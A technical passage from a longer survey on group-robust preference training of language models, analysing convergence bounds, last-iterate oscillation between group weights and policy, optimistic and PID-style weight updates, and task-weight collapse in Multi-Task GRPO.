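In the country survey $N/N_{\min}$ is 8.2. If the algorithm drew each country equally often, a factor of $K = 5$ would take its place, so proportional sampling needs 64% more steps for the same guarantee. (The published statement of the equal-sampling result leaves out this factor of $K$, but the derivation includes it.)

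With the survey's group sizes, $\beta = 1$, and parameters restricted so that no margin can exceed 1, the formula gives about 489,000 steps to guarantee an error of 0.1. Under the same restriction, the untrained policy has a loss of 0.693 on every pair and no policy can get below 0.313, so the untrained policy's error is already at most 0.38. The bound doesn't fall below 0.38 until about step 34,000.

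### The average model and the final model

Proposition 3 bounds the average iterate, but the published GR-DPO algorithm returns the last one. The difference can be large. Suppose one group's loss is $0.5 + \theta/2$, the other's is $0.5 - \theta/2$, and training alternates between $\theta = 0.5$ and $\theta = -0.5$. Each group's loss averages 0.5 over the run, and the average parameter, $\theta = 0$, is the worst-group solution. But at every step, one group or the other has a loss of 0.75.

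The DPO loss is curved, which rules out such an extreme case when the groups have opposite preferences. In the example with one prompt and two opposed groups, the mean of the two losses exceeds 0.693 by about $m^2/8$ at margin $m$. If each group's loss averages within 0.01 of 0.693 over the run, the root-mean-square margin is at most about 0.28, so the policy spends most of the run near the solution. These averages still don't bound the loss at the final step, because in a run of 10,000 steps, a loss that is 0.5 higher during the last 100 raises the average by only 0.005.

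Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that for a large class of algorithms, including the mirror descent family to which multiplicative weights belong, the last iterate can cycle or even behave chaotically while the average converges. They also give a general method for turning a guarantee about the average into one about the last iterate, but it requires each player's payoff to be linear in that player's own strategy. The weighted loss doesn't meet this requirement when the model is a neural network, because it is linear in the group weights but not in the network's parameters.

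With a convex loss, a simpler remedy is to return the average model, which requires storing one extra copy of the parameters. This works because the average model's loss is no higher than the average of the individual models' losses, but that bound can fail for a deep network. In a tiny network whose margin on a pair is the product $uv$ of two parameters, the settings $u = v = 2$ and $u = v = -2$ both give a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.018. Their average, $u = v = 0$, gives a margin of zero and a loss of 0.693. Deep networks have many such symmetries, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged.

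Averaging networks often works anyway, especially when they start from the same model. Corrado and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on general chat preferences and another on coding preferences, then averaged their parameters in different proportions. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often an automated judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's, the chat model scored 16.1% and the coding model 9.9%. An average weighted three quarters toward the chat model scored 17.6%, higher than either model alone, but one weighted three quarters toward the coding model scored 8.5%, lower than either. The scores come from separate runs and some of the differences may be noise, but they show why averaging needs to be tested case by case.

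In practice, the released model is often neither the average iterate nor the last one. Corrado and colleagues save a checkpoint every half pass through the data and choose the earliest whose held-out accuracy is statistically close to the best. Ramesh and colleagues cut the policy's learning rate to a tenth and halve the weight step size whenever the worst country's validation loss has not improved for 4,000 iterations. Smaller steps can help the last iterate settle, but the evidence that it has settled somewhere good comes from the held-out score rather than the theorem.

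### How many steps a guarantee takes

For the resampling version of AutoMixAlign, Corrado and colleagues state a theorem with explicit numbers. Suppose every loss is at most 1, and the policy player's regret is at most $C\sqrt{T}$ whatever sequence of tasks comes up. Then every task's loss, averaged over the run, is at most $V + \varepsilon$ once

$$T \ge \max\Big(\frac{64\,C^2}{\varepsilon^2}, \; \frac{32\,K \log K}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

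The convergence proofs give a value of $C$ for one case, a linear model with a squared loss, where $C = 4\sqrt{2}$. An error of 0.1 then requires $64 \times 32 / 0.01 = 204{,}800$ steps. The proofs give no value for the DPO loss on a neural network.

Their DPO runs used batches of 256 pairs for three epochs. With 100,000 pairs, that would be about 1,170 steps, at which the formula gives an error of 1.3, more than the largest loss the theorem allows. Larger batches would not lower this error, because the theorem already assumes that the policy player receives the chosen task's exact average loss. One of their comparisons used 12,500 pairs for one epoch, or about 49 steps at the same batch size.

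The proof also uses a further condition on the length of the run, which the theorem doesn't state, to control the randomness in which tasks come up. For three tasks and a 95% chance of success, this raises the requirement to about 472,000 steps. The weight step size stays at $1/(4K)$ however long training lasts, so the weight player's regret per step need not shrink to zero. The last stage of the proof leaves this out by dropping a term. With the term restored, the argument shows only that the worst task's average loss is at most $3V + \varepsilon$.

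That weaker bound is still useful if $V$ is close to zero. AutoMixAlign aims for this by measuring each task's loss relative to the loss of a model trained on that task alone, so $V$ is near zero if one model can match all the separate ones. If the tasks conflict, no single model can do this, and the theorem as stated is unproved. The published runs also used different settings from the theorem's. With three tasks, the theorem sets the weight step size to 1/12 and splits half of the sampling probability equally among the tasks, whereas the runs used a step size of 1 and split only a tenth equally.

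Training may need far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of steps these bounds suggest. The bounds have to hold for every problem that meets the assumptions, and each inequality in a proof can add slack. Soma and colleagues tested three algorithms on US census records, training linear models to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000, with six groups defined by race and sex. For all three, the average iterate's error fell at roughly the predicted $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate. One got within 0.0001 of the optimum in a million steps, while $1/\sqrt{T}$ is 0.001 even before including any constants. But these were convex problems, and the runs lasted two million steps.

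### The cost of sampling

With sampled data, the natural measure of the work required is the number of examples drawn. The table shows how that count depends on the number of groups when losses are convex, omitting constants and the limits on losses, gradients and parameters. The last column gives the numerator's value for the survey's five countries.

| Method | Draws per step | Total draws for error $\varepsilon$ | Survey numerator |
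|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues), groups drawn equally | 1 | $K^2 \log K / \varepsilon^2$ | 40 |
| GR-DPO, groups drawn by size | 1 | $K (N/N_{\min}) \log K / \varepsilon^2$ | 66 |
| One draw from every group | $K$ | $K \log K / \varepsilon^2$ | 8 |
| One group drawn by its current weight | 1 | $K \log K / \varepsilon^2$ | 8 |
| Lower limit for any algorithm | any | $K / \varepsilon^2$ | 5 |

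The third and fourth rows come from *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023), and the lower limit comes from Soma and colleagues. Every row except the lower limit is an upper bound, so an algorithm may do better than its bound.

The extra factor of $K$ in the first row arises because the algorithm multiplies the observed loss by $K$ to correct for drawing each group with probability $1/K$, and the proof uses the largest value this estimate can take. Drawing groups by their current weights removes the multiplier from the policy's gradient, but the weight update still has to divide by the sampling probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the divisor, which biases the estimate slightly but keeps it from becoming huge when a group's weight is low.

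No algorithm can avoid an error that grows with the number of groups, $K$, because it has to learn each group's loss from noisy samples. Soma and colleagues prove this lower bound using groups that are alike except that one has a slightly higher loss. When $T$ samples are split among $K$ groups, some group receives only about $T/K$ of them, too few to detect a difference much smaller than $\sqrt{K/T}$.

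Soma and colleagues also present an algorithm whose stated complexity matches this limit exactly, but Zhang and colleagues found a gap in its proof. The proof bounds the expected error for a group fixed in advance, but the worst group depends on the run. Suppose chance leaves group A's loss 0.1 too high and group B's 0.1 too low in half of all runs, and the reverse in the other half. Each group's expected error is zero, yet every run has a group whose loss is 0.1 too high. Zhang and colleagues close the gap with a different update for the weights, which adds the $\log K$ in the table.

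These counts assume fresh draws from each group's population. If a run goes through a fixed dataset several times, the guarantee covers only the loss on that dataset, which is the objective in Proposition 3. On new data, the number of examples from each group limits the guarantee, however many steps the run takes. Zhang and colleagues show that, with a modified objective, the error on a group with $n$ examples can shrink as $(\log K)/\sqrt{n}$ if $n is at most the square of the smallest group's size. This is close to the best rate for learning from that group alone.

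### Without convexity

The two-regret argument uses convexity twice, first to bound the policy player's regret and then to bound the averaged model's loss by the average loss over the run. The second use could be avoided by keeping all the checkpoints and picking one at random for each prompt, instead of averaging their parameters. Each group's expected loss would then equal its average over the run. The first use is harder to replace, because gradient descent on a non-convex loss can get stuck far from the best policy for the given group weights.

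Proofs for non-convex losses therefore give weaker guarantees. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies multiplicative weights to an estimate of how far each task's loss is above its lowest achievable value. It proves the usual $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate for the average iterate when the losses are convex, but for smooth non-convex losses it proves only that training comes close to a Pareto stationary point, where the gradient $\sum_g w_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$ is zero for some set of weights. At such a point, no small change to the parameters improves every task at once to first order.

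Pareto stationarity is a much weaker property than low worst-group loss. In the example of two opposed groups, every value of $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 is Pareto stationary, because any change that helps one group hurts the other. This includes the worst-group solution $p = 0.5$, the ordinary average solution $p = 0.8$, and $p = 0.99$, where the minority's loss is 4.6.

The guaranteed convergence is also slower. The bound on the length of the weighted gradient falls as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The bound applies to the best step of the run, which need not be the last, so it doesn't identify which model to use. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a single non-convex loss has the same rate, as He and colleagues point out. The slower rate therefore comes from non-convexity in general, while the lack of any guarantee about the worst group is specific to problems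 with several objectives.

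## Why weights and policy can circle each other

The convergence proofs bound an average over the run, so they don't guarantee that the final model is good. It can be poor if the weights and the policy keep overshooting, first toward one group and then toward the other. Whether these swings die out depends on the curvature of the losses, the two step sizes and the order of the updates. A one-parameter model can show all three effects.

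### What counts as oscillation

In the noise-free case, where every group's loss is computed exactly, training oscillates if the policy and the weights repeatedly cross their equilibrium values and each reverses in response to the other's earlier movement. The oscillation is damped if the swings shrink, sustained if they stay the same size and growing if they get larger.

Near an equilibrium, we can approximate the updates by linear equations whose solutions have the form $e^{st}$. The system oscillates exactly when $s$ has a nonzero imaginary part. The swings shrink if the real part of $s$ is negative and grow if it is positive.

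Random jitter can look like circling on a plot, but it comes from the sample of pairs in each step and disappears when the losses are exact. A change in the worst group can also look like circling when the groups' losses are just falling at different rates. For example, if the weights are fixed and group A's loss falls as $2e^{-t/100}$ while group B's falls as $1.5e^{-t/300}$, group A is the worst until step 43 and group B is the worst from then on, without any oscillation.

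The weight curve alone is weak evidence, because the log-ratio of two weights is a running total of the loss gap and therefore peaks when the gap crosses zero, whatever made the gap change. Freezing the weights is a better test. It stops a true oscillation, but losses still jitter and the worst group can still change through learning. (Noise can also keep restarting a damped oscillation, so a real run may contain a mixture.)

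### A model with one parameter

Let the policy have one parameter $\theta$, and let the two groups have losses

$$L_A = \tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2, \qquad L_B = \tfrac12(\theta + 1)^2.$$

Group A wants $\theta = 1$ and group B wants $\theta = -1$. The worst-group solution is $\theta = 0$, where both losses are 0.5. Write $u = \log(w_A/w_B)$ for the log-ratio of the weights, $a$ for the weight step size and $b$ for the policy's learning rate. The loss gap $L_A - L_B$ is $-2\theta$, and the gradient of the weighted loss is $\theta - (w_A - w_B) = \theta - \tanh(u/2)$. One step in GR-DPO's order, weights first, is then

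$$u \leftarrow u - 2a\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - b\big(\theta - \tanh(u/2)\big),$$

where the second update uses the new $u$. The table follows a run with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$ that starts with equal weights and a policy leaning toward group A.

| Step | $\theta$ | Loss of A | Loss of B | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
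| 13 | −0.27 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 21 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 27 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The policy reaches the worst-group solution at step 6 but overshoots it because group B still has 85% of the weight. From then until step 15, group A has the higher loss and less than half the weight. The second overshoot is about half as large as the first.

Near the equilibrium, $\tanh(u/2)$ is close to $u/2$. If the steps are small, the two updates are approximately $\dot\theta = -b(\theta - u/2)$ and $\dot u = -2a\theta$, where a dot means the rate of change per step. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

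$$\ddot\theta + b\,\dot\theta + ab\,\theta = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s^2 + bs + ab = 0.$$

This is the equation of a spring with friction. The friction term $b\dot\theta$ comes from the curvature of the losses, which pulls the policy toward the minimum of the current weighted loss, and the spring term $ab\,\theta$ comes from the weights. The characteristic roots are $s = \tfrac12\big(-b \pm \sqrt{b^2 - 4ab}\big)$, which are complex when $a > b/4$.

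### The two step sizes

With $b = 0.1$, the equation gives the following behaviour for different weight steps.

| Weight step $a$ | Steps to shrink by a factor $e$ | Period in steps | Size of each overshoot relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 189 | none | none |
| 0.025 | about 20 | none | none |
| 0.1 | 20 | 73 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 29 | 0.49 |

Below $b/4$, a larger weight step makes the system settle faster. Above $b/4$, the real part of $s$ is $-b/2$ whatever the value of $a$, so a larger weight step only adds more oscillations within the same settling time. A larger policy step does speed up settling, until the step is so large that it makes the policy unstable.

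The order of the updates also matters, though the smooth approximation doesn't show it. In the exact linearised updates, GR-DPO's order multiplies the swings by $\sqrt{1-b}$ per step, or 0.949 here, so they shrink by a factor $e$ in 19 steps. If both players update simultaneously from the old values, the factor is $\sqrt{1 - b + ab}$, or 0.975, and the same reduction takes 39 steps. With $a$ above 1, simultaneous updates make small swings grow, while GR-DPO's order still damps them. The convergence proof for GR-DPO covers the simultaneous version. The difference in order changed only a constant in the bound on the average iterate, but it can determine whether the last iterate settles.

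Ramesh and colleagues describe an exact version for linear models with a squared loss. It solves for the best policy under the current weights at every step, which removes the policy's delay. In the one-parameter model, the policy would jump straight to $\tanh(u/2)$, and near equilibrium each step would multiply $u$ by $1-a$. If $a$ is below 1, the weights don't overshoot. Between 1 and 2, they overshoot at every step but still settle. Above 2, they never settle. With $a = 3$, for example, group A's weight ends up alternating between 0.93 and 0.07.

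### Losses without curvature

If the losses are instead $L_A = -\theta$ and $L_B = \theta$, the gap is still $-2\theta$, but the weighted loss no longer pulls the policy toward a minimum. The friction term therefore disappears, and the equation becomes $s^2 + ab = 0$. The smooth version circles the equilibrium at a constant distance.

Simultaneous updates spiral outward, because each step moves along the tangent to the circle and so ends slightly outside it. Near equilibrium, the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+ab}$ per step. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, it doubles about every 28 steps, roughly once per cycle. Smaller steps slow the growth but do not reverse it. If both step sizes are $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a run of $T$ steps, as in the convergence proofs up to constants, the total growth over the run approaches $e^{1/2} = 1.65$. The final policy is then about 65% further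 from equilibrium than the first, in the natural units of the circle, however long the run, even though the average converges.

Alternating updates keep circling. As long as $ab$ is below 4, they preserve the quantity

$$\frac{u^2}{2a} + \frac{2\theta^2}{b} - u\theta$$

in the linearised model, so the swings neither die out nor grow. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, prove the general version for gradient updates in unconstrained games with payoff $x_1^\top A x_2$. With step sizes $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ satisfying $\sqrt{\eta_1\eta_2} < 2/\|A\|$, the strategies stay bounded and return again and again close to where they started. Each player's regret also stays bounded, so its average regret falls as $1/T$. Excellent regret and a last iterate that never settles are therefore compatible.

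### What this suggests for DPO and IPO

Real preference losses lie somewhere between these two cases. In the earlier example with one prompt and two groups that want opposite answers, the DPO losses are $-\log\sigma(m)$ and $-\log\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin for the majority's answer. Their gap is exactly $-m$, and the margin that minimises the weighted loss is exactly $u$. If the policy step acts directly on the margin, the linearised equation is

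$$s^2 + \tfrac{b}{4}s + \tfrac{ab}{4} = 0,$$

which oscillates when $a > b/16$. With the same step sizes as before, the period is about 57 steps, and swings take 80 steps to shrink by a factor $e$ instead of 20.

The optimiser changes log-probabilities, and the margin is $\beta$ times the change in their difference. Under plain gradient descent, a step of $b$ on the log-odds therefore acts as a step of $\beta^2 b$ on the margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, the step is 100 times smaller, which pushes the loop further toward oscillation. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradients, so the factor of 100 would not hold exactly.

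The curvature of the DPO loss is $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.25 at a margin of zero, 0.105 at 2 and 0.018 at 4. It shrinks equally for positive and negative margins, but the consequences differ. At a margin of 4 the gradient is also only 0.018, so the pair has almost no influence on the policy. This is usual when the prompt names the group and the model learns each group's preferences separately. Both the damping and the force that would drive a swing are then weak, so slow drift is more likely than large cycles.

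At a margin of −4, the gradient is 0.98 and the curvature only 0.018, so the loss is nearly a straight line. Suppose two groups' margins are $\theta - 4$ and $-\theta - 4$, and the rest of the model stays fixed. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, the period is about 29 steps and the damping time is more than 1,100 steps, or about 40 cycles. This is an extreme case, because training a real model would usually adjust other parameters to reduce both losses. Still, it suggests that undamped swings are more likely among groups whose pairs the policy still gets badly wrong.

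The squared IPO loss has the same curvature at every margin, so its damping doesn't fade. That is no guarantee against oscillation. For two directly opposed groups with a target margin of $\tau$, measuring the policy in units of $\tau$ turns the problem into the quadratic model, with policy step $2b$ and weight step $2\tau^2 a$. The country survey used a target of 50 and a weight step of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which corresponds to 0.0025 in the quadratic model. Oscillation would then need a policy step below 0.01, meaning a policy that takes more than 100 steps to cover about 63% of the distance to its target. Fine-tuning could easily be that slow. But the survey prompts name the country, so the groups are not directly opposed, and the optimiser was a version of Adam. The calculation shows only that a tiny-looking weight step doesn't rule oscillation out. (The next section takes up the weight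 swings that people have observed in language models.)

### Zero-sum games without damping

The known divergence theorems cover the undamped case in games with a finite table of payoffs. Each player assigns probabilities to a list of options, and the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. An equilibrium is interior if it gives every option a positive probability. For example, the equilibrium of matching pennies is interior because both players choose each side of the coin half the time.

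Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that when both players use multiplicative weights, the pair of mixtures moves away from interior equilibria and toward the boundary, where some probabilities approach zero. No step reduces the distance from equilibrium, measured by KL divergence. The result also holds when the players use different step sizes, decreasing step sizes, or related rules such as gradient descent. The players' average mixtures still converge, which is consistent with the two-regret argument.

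Discrete steps cause the outward drift. In continuous time, the same dynamics keep returning close to earlier states, and some researchers had expected multiplicative weights to do the same. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) showed that any constant step size instead leads to the boundary when the equilibrium is interior. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) extends the negative result to almost all two-player zero-sum games, where the mixtures do not remain within a reasonable range of the equilibrium forever. Its theorem does not cover rock-paper-scissors, which fails one of the assumptions.

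Without noise, multiplicative weights that start exactly at equilibrium stay there. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) studies a noisy version in which each player samples an option from its mixture and updates from the resulting payoffs. With fixed step sizes, this noise drives the mixtures away from equilibrium even when they start on it. In two-player games, the players end up spending almost all their time close to pure strategies, where each puts nearly all its probability on one option. For group weights, a pure strategy would mean training on a single group.

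None of this transfers directly to preference training. The theorems describe the weight update when the policy's side provides no damping. The quadratic model also has an interior equilibrium and uses multiplicative weights, but it converges because the policy player's loss is curved. The noise in GR-DPO also differs, because it comes from drawing a random preference pair rather than a random option from each player's mixture.

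### Optimistic updates

If the trouble is that the weights respond too late, one remedy is to use the direction in which the gap is moving. Optimistic multiplicative weights replace the latest loss in the exponent with an extrapolation, $2L_g^t - L_g^{t-1}$. For two groups the log-ratio then changes by

$$a\,(\text{gap}_t) + a\,(\text{gap}_t - \text{gap}_{t-1}).$$

When group A's loss is higher than B's but the gap is shrinking, the second term is negative, so A's weight rises more slowly or may even begin to fall.

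Applying optimism only to the weights in the quadratic model changes the friction term from $b$ to $b(1+a)$. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, the settling time falls from 20 steps to about 13. With the straight-line losses, optimism is the only source of friction, and swings that would otherwise continue forever shrink by a factor of $e$ in about 40 steps.

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, prove that the last iterate converges when both players use optimistic multiplicative weights in a zero-sum game with a finite payoff table. The equilibrium must be unique, which is true for almost every payoff table. The step size $\eta$ can stay constant but must be small enough. The players can start from any mixtures that give every option a positive probability, but how small $\eta$ must be depends on where they start, and the theorem doesn't give a threshold for a given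 game. Until the players are close to equilibrium, their KL divergence from it falls by at least an amount of order $\eta^3$ per step. After that, every step contracts the remaining distance.

Convergence can nevertheless be extremely slow. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, construct a family of games with two options per player and the loss table

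$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 + \delta & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At equilibrium, the row player chooses the first row with probability $1/(1+\delta)$, which is 0.99 for $\delta = 0.01$. Early in the run, the first row does better for a long time, so the row player builds up a large log-ratio in that row's favour. The column player then moves toward its own equilibrium and overshoots it, because the row player needs many more steps to reduce that log-ratio. After about $1/\delta$ steps, the players are still a constant distance from equilibrium, measured by their total possible gain from best replies. In the simulation with $\delta = 0.01$, the first row's probability came within about $e^{-50}$ of 1, and Cai and colleagues needed 1,000 digits of precision to track it.

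This is the same delay as in the earlier table of accumulated losses, but here extrapolating from the last change cannot remove it. Old payoffs soon stop influencing optimistic gradient descent-ascent, which updates the probabilities directly and projects them back onto the simplex. Its last-iterate error falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ in every such game, with constants that depend only on the number of options and the size of the payoffs.

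Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, follow the accumulated payoffs instead of the probabilities and define an energy that falls as the players approach equilibrium. Convergence is slow near the boundary of the simplex because the energy is almost flat there, so each step barely lowers it. This flatness comes from the softmax, which changes little when log-ratios are large. Raising a log-ratio from 0 to 1 takes a weight from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 5 to 6 only takes it from 0.993 to 0.998.

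The number of steps needed grows exponentially in $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest probability at the equilibrium, so halving $\delta$ roughly squares that number. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. They also show that, with two options per player, the best iterate of a run has an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms, measured by the gain from best replies. The run therefore passes through a good point even if it doesn't end at one. No such guarantee holds for KL divergence, because in some games every iterate of a long run is far from equilibrium by that measure.

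For group weights, the unfavourable case would be an equilibrium in which some group has a small but positive weight. An example would be an easy group that becomes the worst-scoring one only when training neglects it.

### Looking ahead and playing the average

In another remedy, each player updates against a prediction of the opponent's next move. In *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, Fasoulakis, Pantazis and colleagues (2021) make the prediction with a very large step $\xi$, which comes close to a best reply, and then the real update with a small step $\eta$. In a random game with ten options per player and $\eta = 0.1$, plain multiplicative weights failed to converge, and a smaller step would not have helped. The optimistic version converged very slowly, while the look-ahead version reached machine precision. This version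 was about ten times faster than the optimistic one in small games and hundreds of times faster in larger ones.

Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, prove that this method's error shrinks geometrically, by a constant factor per step that depends on the game. They also show that it is not a no-regret algorithm, so the two-regret argument does not apply to it. The method is hard to use in preference training because every step requires the policy's near-best reply. A single formula gives that reply in a payoff table, but finding it for a language model would mean something close to a full training run each time.

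A third approach, the 2025 reduction from average to last iterates by Cai and colleagues, has each player play the running average of the strategies its learning algorithm has produced. This works because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy. At step $t$, a player can multiply the payoffs it sees against the opponent's current average by $t$ and subtract $t-1$ times the previous payoffs. This recovers the payoffs against the opponent's latest unaveraged strategy, which the underlying algorithm learns from as usual. Applied to optimistic multiplicative weights with $d$ options, the method gives a last-iterate error of order $(\log d)/T$ at every step $T$, without fixing the length of the run in advance. If players see only the payoff of the option they chose, the rate drops to about $T^{-1/5}$. With a neural network as the policy, the subtraction no longer recovers the correct payoffs.

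### The parallel with PID control

Engineers faced the same problem long before anyone used group weights. Integral control on its own tends to overshoot, and the standard fix is to add a proportional term, which responds to the current error. Adding a derivative term, which responds to the error's rate of change, gives a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller.

The connection to training runs through constrained optimisation. The worst-group objective is the same as minimising a ceiling that no group's loss may exceed, and the group weights are the Lagrange multipliers of those constraints, the numbers that set how strongly each constraint counts. In reinforcement learning, a similar multiplier $\lambda$ enforces a limit $d$ on some cost $J_C$, such as a robot's collisions. The usual update adds $K_I(J_C - d)$ to $\lambda$ after each step and keeps $\lambda$ from going below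 zero. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that this is integral control and introduced the missing terms:

$$\lambda = \big(K_P\,(J_C - d) + K_I \textstyle\sum (J_C - d) + K_D\,(\text{recent increase in } J_C)\big)_+$$

The analysis builds on Platt and Barr (1988), who showed that the ordinary multiplier method behaves like a damped oscillator. The proportional term increases the damping without changing the solution.

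For two groups, the corresponding rule sets the log-ratio to $a$ times the sum of past gaps plus $k$ times the current gap. The quadratic model's characteristic equation is then $s^2 + b(1+k)s + ab = 0$. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, oscillation disappears once $k$ reaches about 3.5. Optimistic multiplicative weights are the special case $k = a$, so here $k$ is only 0.5, about a seventh of that value. Setting weights from current losses alone, $w_g \propto e^{\eta L_g}$, is proportional control without the integral term. It doesn't oscillate in this model, but it can leave a permanent gap between the groups.

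Stooke and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gym, where simulated robots reach goals while avoiding hazards. With the ordinary multiplier, costs oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. Raising $K_I$ made the cost swings shorter and smaller until they vanished, but the robots then earned less reward because the multiplier swung between extremes. The quadratic model has the same trade-off. For a given swing in $u$, the swing in $\theta$ is about $\tfrac12\sqrt{b/a}$ times as large, so with a bigger weight step the losses can look steady while the weights still swing widely. Proportional control damped the costs with a much steadier multiplier and kept rewards high over a wide range of $K_I$.

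*Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference in performance between the PID method and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, both had an average task score of 2.91. The PID method had a lower average safety cost (13.7 compared with 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 compared with 64).

Momentum, often used to speed up ordinary training, has the opposite effect from a proportional term when applied to the multipliers. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, prove that positive momentum is equivalent to a smoothed proportional term with a negative sign. Momentum therefore makes a multiplier increase more as the violation improves. In the quadratic model, adding momentum of 0.9 to the log-ratio and cutting the weight step tenfold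 to compensate turns the damped oscillation into a growing one, which roughly doubles every 42 steps.

Noise limits how much proportional control one can use, because the current error is noisier than a long sum of errors. Sohrabi and colleagues trained a classifier on US census data under the constraint that ten groups defined by race and gender receive positive predictions at the same rate. An unsmoothed proportional term made the multipliers unstable. With heavy smoothing, the multipliers settled faster than under the ordinary update, and training accuracy was 92.4% instead of 89%. The largest remaining violation was about 1.7% with both methods.

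Even without noise, the proportional term can be too large. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that adding this term to the multipliers is equivalent to adding a squared penalty on constraint violations to the model's objective. For equality constraints, the two methods give exactly the same sequence of model parameters. A large proportional term therefore acts like a steep penalty, which damps oscillation but requires smaller policy steps. In the quadratic model with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, training becomes unstable again when $k$ exceeds about 19.

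The equivalence holds when the model takes one gradient step per multiplier update. If the model takes several steps, or uses second-order information, the proportional term loses the penalty method's convergence guarantees, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the penalty explicitly. This would apply to a preference-training run that updates its group weights only every few hundred policy steps, which is one reason to consider penalties that add damping directly.

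## Overcorrection when the worst group changes

An adaptive method overcorrects when a group keeps extra weight after it has stopped being the worst, or gets more weight than the gap in scores justifies. The cycles in the previous section can cause this, but so can a single change of worst group. For example, reasoning tasks improve at different speeds. If one task is worst for the first 200 steps and another is worst from then on, the weights built up in the first phase are wrong for the second.

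Nobody knows the equilibrium weights of a real model, so researchers have to judge overcorrection from symptoms such as weights that jump between groups or worst-group results that stay poor despite heavy weighting. Published runs suggest three causes: the weights collapse onto one group, they don't affect the gradient, or they depend too much on earlier training steps.

### Collapse onto one task

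*Multi-Task GRPO* gives the clearest report of collapse. Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on three kinds of puzzle. In Countdown, the model must use arithmetic to turn a few given integers into a target number. In Zebra puzzles, it must match entities to properties from written clues, and in ARC it must find the rule behind three worked examples. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the right format 0.1, and anything else 0.

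The strict worst-task objective put nearly all the weight on the task with the lowest reward. When another task fell behind, that weight moved to it. Countdown, the easiest of the three tasks, received almost no weight after the early steps.

The weight kept swinging, and both worst-task and average accuracy ended low. This is better evidence of overcorrection than near-zero weight on an easy task, because at equilibrium any group that does better than the worst gets no weight.

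The optimiser may have contributed. In their final method, Ramesh and colleagues update the logits behind the weights with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.025. AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so at first a small reward gap moves the weights as fast as a large one. With two tasks, one task's weight rises from 0.50 to roughly 0.7 in about 20 steps, whether the gap is 0.4 or 0.04. If the strict run used the same optimiser, its weights could have moved much further than a narrow gap justified.

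A milder objective doesn't necessarily prevent the collapse. Ramesh and colleagues aim to maximise average reward while keeping the rewards of every pair of tasks within $\varepsilon$ of each other. They turn this into a max-min problem in which an adversary chooses the task weights, with a penalty of $\varepsilon$ for each unit of weight moved away from equal shares. The adversary therefore moves weight from a task to the worst task only if the first task's reward is more than $\varepsilon$ higher. With rewards of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.70 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, its best weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the middle task keeps its share and the easy task loses all of its weight.

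### Adding recent improvement to the score

The fix in Multi-Task GRPO changes the score instead. Two tasks may have the same low reward while one is improving quickly and the other has stalled, and the stalled one has the stronger claim to extra weight. Ramesh and colleagues therefore set the weights from

$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k,$$

where $J_k$ is task $k$'s reward, $I_k$ is the change in its GRPO objective produced by the latest policy update, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Tasks with a below-average $s_k$ gain weight. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a task with a reward of 0.30 that has just improved by 0.02 has the same score as a task with a reward of 0.40 that hasn't improved at all.

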